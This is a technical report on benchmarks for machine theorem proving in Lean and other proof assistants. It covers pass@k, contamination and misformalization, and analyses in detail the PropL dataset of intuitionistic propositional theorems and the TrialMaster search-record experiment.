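# Benchmarks for machine theorem proving in formal languages: completeness, scale and representativeness

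## What a formal proof benchmark contains and what it is judged by

A formal theorem-proving benchmark is a set of mathematical statements written in a language precise enough for a computer to check. An AI system has to prove each statement, and a program called a proof assistant checks whether the proof is correct. The proof assistant rejects text that merely resembles a proof, and because no human has to grade the answers, a system can make thousands of attempts. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare systems and larger, similar collections to train them.

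Benchmark builders have to decide which statements to include, how many, and in what proportions, and make sure that each statement means what it should. Some builders draw formulas from a simple logic, some extract theorems from existing libraries, and others translate competition problems or collect open ones. These methods have different strengths, which can be compared using a few basic terms.

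### A small theorem and its proof

Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, hosts most of the recent benchmarks. An, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Failure*, introduce it with a theorem about two arbitrary propositions, p1 and p2. The arrow means "implies" and the symbol ∨ means "or". In current Lean the theorem looks like this:

```lean
theorem thm (p1 p2 : Prop) : p1 → p1 ∨ p2 := by
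  intro h1
  apply Or.inl
  exact h1
```

The first line, up to `:= by`, is the statement that if p1 holds, then p1 or p2 holds. The other lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that performs one proof step and changes the remaining goals. The proof state consists of the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each.

| Point in the proof | Assumption available | Goal |
|---|---|---|
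| Start | none | p1 → p1 ∨ p2 |
| After `intro h1` | h1: p1 holds | p1 ∨ p2 |
| After `apply Or.inl` | h1: p1 holds | p1 |
| After `exact h1` | | none left |

The first tactic assumes p1 and names the assumption h1. `Or.inl` is the rule that an "or" statement follows from its left half, so applying it leaves only p1 to prove, which is what h1 states. A benchmark item is usually the statement with the proof left blank. Some AI systems write the whole proof at once, while others propose one tactic at a time, each based on the current proof state.

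The tactics construct a proof term, which is a full expression of the argument in Lean's underlying logic (here `fun h1 => Or.inl h1`). A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that this term proves the statement. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a bug in a tactic can therefore cause at worst a confusing error message, not a wrong proof. The kernel can also have bugs. The release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) list fixes for three soundness issues that testers found with the help of AI. Issues of this kind can let Lean accept a false theorem.

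Changing "or" to "and" gives p1 → p1 ∧ p2, which has no proof because p1 may hold while p2 does not. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, so a benchmark could contain it, and every system would fail on that item regardless of ability.

A finished proof leaves out the prover's failed attempts. At the second step of the example, a prover might have tried `Or.inr`, the rule for the right half. The goal would then have been p2, which nothing in the assumptions supports, and the prover would have had to go back. Search information is a record of such failed attempts along with the steps that succeeded. An and colleagues write the dead end into the proof text as an instruction to backtrack, which is not a Lean command and which the kernel does not check. Since ordinary proofs don't contain search information, a dataset builder has to save it during the search or recreate it later.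 *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recreates it by replaying finished Lean proofs, trying a range of tactics from each intermediate state, and keeping both the errors and the successes.

Failed attempts are worth keeping because a pass-or-fail result gives a model little information to learn from. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) point out in *FormalRewardBench* that when the proof assistant's verdict is the training reward, an attempt that goes wrong only at the last step earns the same zero as a worthless one.

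### Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath

Four proof assistants matter for the benchmarks discussed here. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares them as environments for machine learning.

- Lean rests on dependent type theory, a logic in which propositions are types and proofs are objects of those types. Its attraction for benchmark builders is Mathlib, the main community library, which supplies ready definitions for a large part of mathematics.
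- Rocq, which went by the name Coq until recently, uses a closely related logic, the Calculus of Inductive Constructions. Its users have produced large formal proofs, including those of the Four Color Theorem and the Odd Order Theorem, and older benchmarks keep "Coq" in their names.
- Isabelle is a framework for several logics, of which higher-order logic is the usual choice. Its Sledgehammer tool selects relevant facts, calls outside automatic provers and tries to rebuild their proofs inside Isabelle, so some benchmark items may fall to existing automation with little help from a model.
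- Metamath has no tactics. A proof is an explicit list of substitution steps that a very small verifier checks, which makes the format simple to learn from but long. On one set of competition problems, *miniF2F*, Lean proofs are typically ten times shorter than Metamath's, according to *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022).

Jiang and colleagues list twelve benchmarks and similar resources, all of which exist in some version of Lean. Nine exist only in Lean 4, the current version. The shared language makes scores easier to compare. A higher solve rate in Isabelle than in Lean could come from the model, the library, the built-in automation, the interface or the computing budget, and Jiang and colleagues warn against reading such gaps as differences between models.

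### Training data, test sets and pass@k

Large collections of formal mathematics are used to train models and to test them, and the two uses have to be kept separate. Models learn from training data, which can be huge and somewhat messy. A test set measures what a model can do on problems it has not seen, and a few hundred problems are often enough. Zhu and colleagues assembled a training corpus of 33.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and report results on five main benchmarks of 186 to 672 problems each.

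Contamination is the presence of test problems, or their solutions, in the training data. The kernel can't detect it, because a correct proof passes whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Zhu and colleagues filtered out duplicates and examples that overlapped with their benchmarks, which together made up 0.03427% of the corpus, or more than 11 million tokens. Test sets like these would fit into far fewer tokens.

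Text matching alone can miss overlap between training and test data. If a test set contains p1 → p1 ∨ p2 and the training data contains a → a ∨ b, the model has seen the test problem under other variable names. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which presents a Lean system, describes one of the more thorough procedures, which discards a training item if any of five checks finds a match with a benchmark. One check looks for shared sequences of text. Another normalizes variable names and compares the structure of the formal statements, which would catch the renamed theorem. A third strips the names out of proofs and compares the sequences of tactics. This third check probably also discards some items that don't overlap with a benchmark, since many easy theorems have a proof of the shape "intro, apply, exact", but losing some training data is a minor problem compared with an inflated score.

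The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure, so researchers often run a larger number N and count the successes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the standard estimate, in which Cᵢ is the number of correct attempts on problem i:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{\text{number of problems}} \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

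The fraction inside the brackets is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the N, all fail. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a problem and two succeed. Its estimated chance of success is 20% with one attempt and about 78% with five.

Allowing many attempts at each problem is reasonable in Lean because the checker identifies any correct proof, so every extra problem solved is a real gain. It would be dubious if nobody could tell right answers from wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that, for word problems without such a checker, common methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though further sampling kept producing correct answers.

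Pass@k figures still need care when compared, because "attempt" has no fixed meaning. Among the *miniF2F* results that Jiang and colleagues collect, one system's single attempt includes up to 100 queries to a model, and another result comes from 32 runs of 6,400 generations each. Zhu and colleagues compare their pass@8 results with other systems' pass@32 results, but it is not obvious which had the larger budget, because each pass@8 attempt allows up to 30 rounds of interaction with tools, including Lean.

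### Completeness, scalability and representativeness

An and colleagues described PropL, their dataset of theorems from a simple logic, as "complete, scalable, and representative". A benchmark can have one of these properties without the others.

A dataset is complete if every theorem of the class it claims to cover can appear in it. (This differs from the completeness of a logic, which means that the logic can prove everything that is true in the relevant sense.) A dataset's completeness depends mostly on the method that produces its items. A fixed list of a few hundred competition problems is complete only for a class no bigger than the list, whereas a program may be able to generate every possible formula.

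Scalability means that builders can produce more items without a proportional increase in human labor, regardless of how many items exist now. A collection of 600 problems that experts translated one by one is not scalable, but a program that produces problems may be, even if it has produced only 600 so far.

Representativeness is the hardest of the three to define. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's history and find no single precise meaning. Writers have used it to mean typical examples, broad coverage or a miniature of the whole, and sometimes merely to express approval. This report uses the statistical definition, in which a benchmark is representative if its items have the same distribution as a stated population. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, call representativeness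 a mutual property of a sample and a population, so calling a benchmark representative is meaningless without naming the population.

A population of formulas is easy to define. One example is the set of all formulas with exactly two connectives ("and", "or" or "implies"), built from p1, p2, True and False. There are two ways to arrange the connectives, nine ways to choose them and 64 ways to fill the remaining places, which makes 1,152 formulas. They include the provable p1 → p1 ∨ p2 and the unprovable p1 → p1 ∧ p2. A program that picks each formula with equal probability draws samples that are, on average, representative of this population. A program that could generate all 1,152 but nearly always returned the same ten would be complete but unrepresentative.

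The population that most people probably have in mind is the theorems that mathematicians prove, but nobody has a full list of these or knows their distribution. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that in such a case nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative. Random selection does not solve the problem because, as Baltes and Ralph stress, no sample size makes up for drawing from a biased list. A random sample of Mathlib represents what volunteers have chosen to formalize there, which may be rather different from mathematics at large.

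The choice of population matters because a sample that represents all existing formal proofs could look quite unlike one that represents human proofs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs by OpenAI's systems with those in Mathlib. The mix of proof steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. Adjusting for automated tactics reduced the ratio to between 3.4 and 3.9. Some of the remaining gap may reflect different subject matter, which Aryal did not control for. The difference between the two kinds of sample is likely to grow as AI systems write more formal proofs.

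### What a checked proof leaves open

Most benchmarks start from informal mathematics, such as a competition problem in ordinary language, and this brings in one more criterion. A formal statement is faithful if it says what the informal problem says; if not, it is a misformalization. The kernel cannot tell the two apart, because it only ever sees the formal statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a neat example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog about Lean. In slightly different notation, it reads:

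```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ x y z : ℕ, x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The code appears to say that for any natural numbers x, y, z and n, with n at least 3, xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ. Lean compiles it without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem, which the code is named after, is about positive whole numbers, so a correct version has to add the assumption that x, y and z are greater than 0.

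In a benchmark, this error would make the item impossible and lower every system's score. Errors can also raise scores. If the translator had added the assumption n < 3 next to n ≥ 3, the two would contradict each other, and a prover could finish in a line or two because anything follows from a contradiction. *CAM-Bench* (2026) lists subtler ways for a statement to compile and still be wrong: it may omit an assumption, weaken the conclusion, change "for all" to "there exists", or replace the exercise with a similar but easier one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found such errors in five widely used Lean benchmarks.

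If the kernel is sound, a checked proof shows that the formal statement is true, but it does not rule out that the statement is trivial or different from what was intended. A proof can still be substantial evidence that the statement is right. The company Axiom Math recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases, and he considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. His view is reasonable because the theorem gives an exact list, and many mistakes in the list would make the theorem false and hence unprovable. A proof would be much weaker evidence for a typical competition inequality, where a mistake can easily leave a statement that is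 true and easy to prove.

The dependable remedy is to have someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics read the statement. As an example of what can turn up without this check, Xena reports that of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. An expert can usually do this quickly for a short statement, but the work has to be repeated for every item, and builders who aim for scale hope to avoid it. Formulas drawn directly from a logic, such as p1 → p1 ∨ p2, do not need the check because they have no informal original for the formal version to distort.

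## PropL: drawing theorems from the whole of one logic

PropL takes its theorems from intuitionistic propositional logic, which is simple enough that a program can number every formula of a given size and pick numbers at random. Propositional formulas consist of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "implies", with no numbers, sets or "for all". "Intuitionistic" means that proofs must be constructive, so a proof of "A or B" has to establish A or establish B. This rules out some laws of ordinary (classical) logic, such as p1 ∨ (p1 → False), which says that p1 either holds or leads to a contradiction. That formula is a classical tautology, meaning that it is true whether its parts are true or false. Every intuitionistic theorem is a classical tautology, but some classical tautologies are not intuitionistic theorems. Lean can prove these with an extra axiom, so PropL covers only some of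 the propositional formulas that Lean could prove.

### Numbering every formula

An and colleagues use a grammar with six rules. A formula is an atom (a statement such as p1, with no internal structure), True, False, or two smaller formulas joined by ∧ ("and"), ∨ or →. The grammar has no symbol for "not" because p1 → False means "not p1".

Each formula corresponds to a tree with a connective at every branching point and an atom or constant at every leaf. The tree for p1 → p1 ∨ p2 has → at the top, p1 on the left, and the tree for p1 ∨ p2 on the right. A tree with n connectives has n + 1 leaves.

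Counting the formulas means counting the tree shapes and then the ways to label each shape. The number of shapes with n connectives is the Catalan number Cₙ, which starts from C₀ = 1 and follows the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{i-1}\,C_{n-i}$$

One connective sits at the top, and the rule adds up the ways to divide the other n − 1 between the left and right sides. The first values are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. Each connective then has three possible labels, and each leaf has p + 2 (the p atoms, True and False), so the number of formulas is

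$$C_n \cdot 3^n \cdot (p+2)^{n+1}$$

With two connectives and two atoms, this gives 2 × 9 × 64 = 1,152, the small example population from the previous section.

The Catalan numbers also keep the sampling even. A formula with three connectives can have five shapes. Apart from the main connective, two shapes put both connectives on the left, two put both on the right, and one puts one on each side. Choosing among these three divisions with equal probability would produce the balanced shape a third of the time instead of a fifth. An earlier generator, in *Automated Theorem Proving in Intuitionistic Propositional Logic by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), chooses the length of one side uniformly, which creates a similar bias. An and colleagues avoid it by giving each formula its own number.

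The numbering assigns a block of consecutive numbers to each shape. With two connectives and two atoms, formulas of the shape x ∘ (y ∘ z) get the numbers 0 to 575, and those of the shape (x ∘ y) ∘ z get 576 to 1,151. Within a block, the program reads the formula from left to right as a number whose digits alternate between base 4 (for leaves) and base 3 (for connectives). The leaves True, False, p1 and p2 are the digits 0 to 3, and the connectives ∧, ∨ and → are the digits 0 to 2. The calculation for p1 → p1 ∨ p2 is as follows.

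| Symbol | Digit | Value of the place | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 144 | 288 |
| → | 2 | 48 | 96 |
| p1 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| ∨ | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| p2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | | Total | 415 |

Replacing ∨ with ∧ in p1 → p1 ∨ p2 changes one digit from 1 to 0, so the unprovable p1 → p1 ∧ p2 gets number 411. The formula (p1 → p1) ∨ p2 has the same symbols as p1 → p1 ∨ p2 but the other shape, so its number is 576 + 415 = 991.

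The method gives the right answer on a larger example that An and colleagues print. They assign number 760,387,005 to ((p1 ∨ p2) → False) → ((p1 → False) ∧ (p2 → False)), one of De Morgan's laws, and working through the digits gives the same result. (Their prose describes a slightly different order, which starts with the formulas that have the larger left side. For sampling this makes no difference, since any numbering will do if each formula has exactly one number.)

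To draw a formula, the program picks a number uniformly at random from the range and decodes it. This avoids having to list the formulas, whose count grows very quickly.

### From formulas to theorems

Most of the numbered formulas are not theorems, and the theorems are mixed in with the non-theorems. For example, formulas 408 to 411 are p1 → p1 ∧ True, p1 → p1 ∧ False, p1 → p1 ∧ p1 and p1 → p1 ∧ p2, and only 408 and 410 have proofs. Anyone who wants only theorems therefore has to run a prover on each formula.

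The population is only 1,152 formulas, so it is easy to sort by hand. Of these, 444 (39%) have intuitionistic proofs, and the share depends heavily on the formula's main connective.

| Top connective | Formulas | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| ∧ | 384 | 34 |
| ∨ | 384 | 198 |
| → | 384 | 212 |

A formula with ∧ at the top is a theorem only if both sides are, which is rare. Another eight formulas are classical tautologies that have no intuitionistic proof: p1 ∨ (p1 → False), p1 ∨ (p1 → p2), and the versions with the atoms exchanged, the two sides swapped, or both.

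If every formula is equally likely to be drawn, and the prover keeps every theorem and discards everything else, then every theorem is equally likely to end up in the dataset, though some draws are wasted on unprovable formulas. This filtering works because intuitionistic propositional logic, unlike most richer logics, has a decision procedure, a method that always finishes and determines whether a formula is a theorem.

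Lean users already have such a procedure in the tactic `itauto`. According to Mathlib's *Intuitionistic tautology (itauto) decision procedure*, its core handles True, False, "and", "or" and implication, which is exactly PropL's grammar, so in principle this one tactic can solve every item in PropL. The dataset is therefore a poor measure of machines' progress in mathematics, but it is convenient for studying how a model learns to search, because the right answer is always available.

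### The 200,000 sampled theorems

For their experiments, An and colleagues fixed the number of connectives at 16 and sampled 200,000 theorems. They do not state the number of atoms, but it was probably five. The worked Lean proof in their appendix declares five atoms, p1 to p5, although its theorem uses only two. A follow-up with the same first author, *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training* (An, Imani and colleagues, 2024), includes a PropL item with 16 connectives that also declares five atoms but uses only three.

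With 16 connectives and five atoms, the size of the space is

$$C_{16} \cdot 3^{16} \cdot 7^{17} = 35{,}357{,}670 \times 43{,}046{,}721 \times 232{,}630{,}513{,}987{,}207 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{29}$$

The 200,000 theorems amount to less than one formula in 10²⁴. A test theorem is therefore extremely unlikely to repeat a training theorem by chance, even if formulas that differ only in the names of their atoms count as repeats. A model may still have been trained on the same argument many times in other formulas.

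An and colleagues then divided the theorems by proof length. They had a program write the proofs and measured their length in words, both for a single proof without dead ends and as the average over ten proofs with the dead ends left in. Theorems in the lower 66% on both measures went into a training set of 109,887 and a test set of 1,000. Another test set of 1,000 came from above the 80th percentile on both measures. The remaining 88,113 theorems went into none of the three sets.

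This division was meant to test whether a model trained on short proofs could manage longer ones. That is a sensible experiment, but none of the three sets is a uniform sample of theorems. The training set and the easier test set leave out the longer proofs, the harder test set contains only those, and proofs of medium length appear in neither test set. Averaging a model's two test scores therefore does not give its success rate on a uniformly drawn theorem. From the start, most configurations also solved nearly every item in the easier set.

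Proof length also depends on the program that wrote the proof. A theorem could end up in the harder test set because the program wrote a needlessly long proof, and using a different program might have put some theorems in a different set.

### Is PropL complete and scalable?

An and colleagues use the phrase "complete, scalable, and representative" in their introduction, list of contributions and conclusion, but never define the three adjectives. They do justify "representative" by pointing to their uniform sampling. "Complete" is harder to interpret. It might mean that any theorem can appear, or that the proofs include the whole search with its failed attempts, since they complain that existing datasets lack "complete proof trees".

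In this report's sense, which concerns only the theorems that can appear, the numbering is complete for formulas with a given number of connectives and atoms. PropL itself falls slightly short because of a shortcut in its proof generator. To save time, the generator does not let an implication help to prove its own premise. Some theorems need exactly this, such as

$$((p_1 \lor (p_1 \to \text{False})) \to \text{False}) \to \text{False}$$

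To prove it, one assumes h, the implication (p1 ∨ (p1 → False)) → False, and aims for False. The only way to reach False is to use h, which requires proving its premise, p1 ∨ (p1 → False). Neither half is provable without h, but one can prove the right half, p1 → False, by assuming p1 and using h a second time, now with p1 as the left half of its premise. PropL's generator forbids the second use, so it never finds the proof. An and colleagues acknowledge the gap and found that it affected one theorem in a random sample of about 1,000 provable ones. That is rare enough to ignore in most experiments, but the missing theorems all require this kind of reuse, so a model trained on PropL will not learn it from the dataset.

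The limit on atoms matters more if the class is meant to be propositional theorems in general. A formula with 16 connectives has 17 leaves, so it could contain up to 17 different atoms, but only five are available, which excludes any theorem that essentially needs six. Larger values of n and p would fix this, and An and colleagues point out that one can merge the numberings for different sizes. The method can therefore be complete for any finite range of sizes, but the published sample covers only one.

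PropL scales very well because producing another theorem takes a random number, a decoding step and a run of the prover, with no human labor. Hand-collected sources are much smaller. According to the 2018 paper on reinforcement learning, ILTP, a library of problems for intuitionistic logic, contained only 128 provable theorems, probably too few to train a neural network. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) have since used the same general approach to build PITA, a dataset of more than 23 million propositional statements in Lean that models must classify as true or false. It is over a hundred times the size of PropL's sample.

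Scaling up in this way adds more formulas of the same sort, but it may not add much variety. How much it adds depends on what a typical theorem in the population looks like.

### Representative of which theorems?

An and colleagues describe PropL's theorems as "uniformly sampled from the entire set of propositional logic theorems". Taken literally, this is impossible, because the set is infinite and equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. The usual solution, which Genitrini and Kozik (2012) describe in *In the full propositional logic, 5/8 of classical tautologies are intuitionistically valid*, is to sample uniformly among formulas of a fixed size and track how the proportions change as the size grows. The limit, if there is one, is called the asymptotic density. It is not quite a probability, because each single formula has density 0 while all the formulas together have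 density 1, as Grygiel, Idziak and Zaionc (2018) note in *How big is BCI fragment of BCK logic*.

Once the size of the theorems is fixed, PropL's claim to be representative makes sense and is very nearly true. Its 200,000 theorems represent the intuitionistic theorems with 16 connectives and probably five atoms, apart from those the generator misses. Few benchmarks have a population defined this exactly.

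Even so, whether the draw is uniform depends on what counts as one formula. PropL's numbering treats p1 → p1 and p2 → p2 as different, so a formula that uses a single atom appears in five versions and one that uses all five atoms appears in 120. The draw therefore favors formulas with many different atoms. Tong and colleagues count formulas that differ only in the names of their atoms as one, and ignore the order and grouping of the parts in "and" and "or" statements when they measure how varied their dataset is. Both conventions are reasonable, but a draw that is uniform under one is not uniform under the other.

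It is harder to say whether this population is worth representing. Mathematicians have worked out what large random tautologies look like, and their results give some reason to doubt that it is.

In *Classical and intuitionistic logic are asymptotically identical*, Fournier, Gardy and colleagues (2007) studied formulas built only from atoms and implication. Any such formula has the form A₁ → (A₂ → (… → (Aₘ → r))), with premises A₁ to Aₘ and an atom r as its conclusion. They call it a simple tautology if one of the premises is r itself, as in p2 → (p1 → p2). A prover can then ignore everything else in the formula. They proved that, among very long formulas, the proportion of classical tautologies that are simple approaches 1 as the number of atoms grows. Simple tautologies have constructive proofs, so in the same limit almost all classical tautologies are also intuitionistic theorems.

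"Almost all" requires a lot of atoms. The proof puts the density of simple tautologies at (4k + 1)/(2k + 1)² and gives an upper bound for the density of all tautologies:

$$1 - \frac{k(k-1)}{(k+1)^2} - \frac{2k(k-1)^2}{(k+2)^4}$$

These formulas guarantee that at least 87% of tautologies are simple with 100 atoms, but only about 46% with five atoms, as in PropL. The true share with five atoms could be higher, but the theorem alone does not show that nearly all of those tautologies are simple.

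Lescanne's experiment gives a better idea of what happens at a finite size. Lescanne (2022), in *Almost All Classical Theorems Are Intuitionistic*, generated 20,000 random formulas, again with implication only, each with 100 leaves and no fixed limit on the number of atoms. Formulas that differed only in the names of their atoms counted as the same. Of the 20,000, only 759 were classical tautologies, and 733 of these (96.6%) were what Lescanne calls cheap. A cheap theorem is one that a few quick checks can recognize:

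- The conclusion, which here may be a compound formula, is already one of the premises.
- The premises include some atom a as well as a → r, where r is the conclusion, so one step of reasoning finishes the proof.
- The formula passes one of these checks after the program has removed premises that are themselves easy theorems.

Lescanne's program did not settle whether the other 26 tautologies have intuitionistic proofs. Either way, when a random formula with 100 leaves is a theorem, the reason is usually very short, even though the formula looks complicated.

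Both results cover only formulas built from implication, and PropL's grammar has more symbols. Genitrini and Kozik study a language much closer to PropL's, with implication, "and", "or" and False. In that language, the share of classical tautologies that are also intuitionistic theorems tends to 5/8. The reasoning behind this number is useful because it also shows what the tautologies look like.

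A place in a formula is positive if making that part true is enough to make the whole formula true, and negative if making it false is enough. The path to a positive place starts at the top of the formula and goes only to either side of an "or" or to the right side of an implication. The path to a negative place goes to the left side of an implication in a positive place, and from there only through "and". In p1 → p1 ∨ p2, the first p1 is in a negative place, and the second p1 and the p2 are in positive places.

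Genitrini and Kozik show that, when k is large, almost all long tautologies hold for one of two reasons. Some have False in a negative place, which means that the formula assumes something impossible. These make up about 5/8 · 1/k of all formulas, and all of them are intuitionistic theorems. The others have the same atom in a positive and a negative place, and make up about 11/8 · 1/k of all formulas. Of this 11/8, a portion of 5/8 is constructive, including p1 → p1 ∨ p2, and the rest is not, including p1 ∨ (p1 → p2). The intuitionistic share is therefore

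$$\frac{5/8 + 5/8}{5/8 + 11/8} = \frac{5}{8}$$

PropL also has True, which Genitrini and Kozik leave out, but their method extends to it. A formula with True at a positive leaf is always an intuitionistic theorem. A random formula of any size has on average exactly one positive leaf, because "or" passes positivity to both sides, implication to one and "and" to neither. For large k, True therefore adds about 1/k to both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, which becomes (18/8)/(24/8), or 3/4. The limits vary widely between sets of symbols. Those in the table come from Fournier and colleagues (the first row), Genitrini and Kozik (the next four) and this extension of their count (the last).

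| Symbols besides atoms | Share of classical tautologies that are intuitionistic theorems, in the limit |
|---|---|
| → | 1 |
| →, ∨ | 3/13 |
| →, ∨, False | 2/7 |
| →, ∨, ∧ | 5/11 |
| →, ∨, ∧, False | 5/8 |
| →, ∨, ∧, False, True (PropL's grammar) | 3/4 |

The table has two implications for PropL. First, if its population is taken to be the tautologies of classical logic, sampling uniformly from intuitionistic theorems would exclude about a quarter of them in the limit, all of one kind. Second, the properties of a "typical" theorem depend on details of the grammar that have little to do with mathematics. For example, adding a symbol for True changes the proportions, even though people rarely need one to state a theorem.

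These limits apply to very long formulas with very many atoms, and PropL's formulas are much shorter and have far fewer atoms. In the population with two connectives and two atoms, 444 of 452 classical tautologies (98%) are intuitionistic theorems, well above the limit of 3/4. PropL's formulas have 17 leaves and only seven symbols to put on them, so they often repeat atoms, and more of them probably have less obvious proofs than the limits suggest. But nearly all of them also contain a constant, since the chance that a formula with 17 leaves contains neither True nor False is (5/7)¹⁷, or about 0.3%. In the small population, 414 of the 444 theorems contain at least one constant.

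The example that An, Imani and colleagues print fits the pattern. It has the form p5 → (False → (… ∧ False)), where the dots stand for a formula with 13 connectives. The second premise is False, from which anything follows, so that formula is irrelevant. Three tactics are enough for a proof, two to assume the premises and one to draw the conclusion from False. The proof in the dataset takes five because PropL's generator first splits the "and" and then proves each half from False separately. Proofs this short are not unusual in PropL, where 21,000 statements have proofs of three to five tactics.

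A uniform sample can contain difficult theorems, and PropL's harder test set selects the ones with the longest proofs. But theorems that people find useful, surprising or worth naming are a tiny part of the space, and uniform sampling does not favor them. The De Morgan law numbered 760,387,005, for example, is one of about 1.6 billion formulas with six connectives and two atoms, all equally likely to be drawn.

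Tong and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they wanted problems that need long arguments. They describe their set of unrestricted formulas as broad but generally shallow, meaning that the formulas vary greatly but most have fairly short proofs. To include longer proofs, they added a family of formulas based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of these formulas can be exponentially long.

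Which method did better in the experiment depended on the population of formulas. The experiment compared models trained to write out a proof before answering "true" or "false" with models trained to answer immediately. The test statements always had longer proofs than the training statements. Writing out the proof generally helped on the unrestricted formulas, particularly for larger models. It hurt on the pigeonhole formulas, where a model with 7 billion parameters did as much as 50 percentage points worse than its counterpart that answered immediately.

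## PropL and APRIL: proof data that records failed attempts

Provers that work one tactic at a time usually learn from finished proofs, in which every step succeeds. On a new theorem some of their tactics fail, and they then have to choose the next one in a situation that never occurs in their training data. An and colleagues built PropL to remove this mismatch by supplementing each theorem's finished proof with records of whole searches, including dead ends. From these records, a prover is meant to learn to give lower priority to tactics similar to one that has failed, and at least to avoid repeating the same one.

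### Focused proof search

PropL's searches come from a method called focused proof search, which separates harmless steps from steps that involve a choice. One half of the De Morgan law from the previous section shows how it works:

$$((p_1 \lor p_2) \to \text{False}) \to (p_2 \to \text{False})$$

In words, if "p1 or p2" is false, then p2 is false.

The first phase, inversion, applies the steps that cannot make a provable goal unprovable, so the program never has to undo them. When the goal is an implication, the program assumes the left side and tries to prove the right side. When the goal is an "and", it proves both halves, and when an assumption is an "or", it considers both cases. In the example, inversion produces the assumptions h1, which is (p1 ∨ p2) → False, and h2, which is p2. The remaining goal is False.

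In the second phase, chaining, the program has to guess. It can pick an implication among the assumptions and try to prove its left side, or, if the goal is an "or", pick one half to prove. When a choice fails, the program backtracks to that choice and tries another option. Here the only implication is h1, so the next goal is p1 ∨ p2. Trying to prove the left half, p1, fails, but the right half, p2, is exactly h2. With p1 ∨ p2 proved, h1 gives False.

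In the training text, An and colleagues number the proof states so that each instruction to backtrack can name the state to return to. In slightly simplified form, a record of this search would look like this:

| State | Assumptions | Goal | Next line of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the whole theorem | `intro h1` |
| 1 | h1 | p2 → False | `intro h2` |
| 2 | h1, h2 | False | `have h3 : p1 ∨ p2 := by` |
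| 3 | h1, h2 | p1 ∨ p2 | `apply Or.inl` |
| 4 | h1, h2 | p1 | no solution, return to state 3 |
| 3 | h1, h2 | p1 ∨ p2 | `apply Or.inr` |
| 5 | h1, h2 | p2 | `exact h2` |
| 6 | h1, h2, h3 | False | `exact h1 h3` |

Deleting `apply Or.inl` and the instruction after it leaves an ordinary Lean proof.

State 4 also shows why the program uses the shortcut that makes PropL lose about one provable theorem in 1,000. Without the shortcut, the program could try to prove p1 by using h1 again. That requires p1 ∨ p2, the goal it is already trying to prove, so it could loop.

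A search that happened to try `Or.inr` first would contain no dead end. An and colleagues therefore randomized the choices in the chaining phase and recorded ten searches of varying length for each theorem.

### The TrialMaster experiment

In 2024, An and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on these records to produce TrialMaster. They used two records for each of the 109,887 training theorems, chosen from the shortest four or five of the ten (the paper gives both numbers). At test time, TrialMaster takes the whole search so far as input and writes the next line. If the line is a tactic, Lean computes the new state. If it is an instruction to return, the system gives the model the earlier state again. The model proposes only one line per turn, and the attempt ends if Lean rejects a tactic.

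The main baseline was the same Llama model fine-tuned on finished proofs of the same theorems, paired with a conventional depth-first search program. The model proposed 2 to 20 tactics for each state. The program tried them in turn and went back to the previous state if all failed.

The systems differed mainly on the harder test set of 1,000 theorems. The table also includes three variants of TrialMaster, which use no outside search program.

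| System | Training data | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| TrialMaster | short search records | 88.7% |
| Depth-first search, best setting | finished proofs | 88.4% |
| Variant | search records, with no training loss on failed steps | 75.6% |
| Variant | search records of any length | 72.4% |
| Variant | finished proofs | 59.3% |

Much of the gap between 88.7% and 59.3% probably comes from the ability to backtrack, whether learned or supplied by an outside program, so it is weaker evidence for training on failures than its size suggests. The weaker model had never learned to backtrack, and no outside program did so for it. When depth-first search handles the backtracking, the gap shrinks to three theorems out of 1,000. With this many theorems, a success rate near 88% has a standard error of about one point, so the two systems were effectively level.

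TrialMaster's advantage over the search program was that it called Lean less often. On the harder test set, the best depth-first setting called Lean 31,101 times, 72% more than TrialMaster. However, these counts exclude the language model's own computation. At every step, TrialMaster rereads a growing history and writes out the rest of the proof, although the system keeps only the first tactic. It is therefore unclear which system needed less computing overall.

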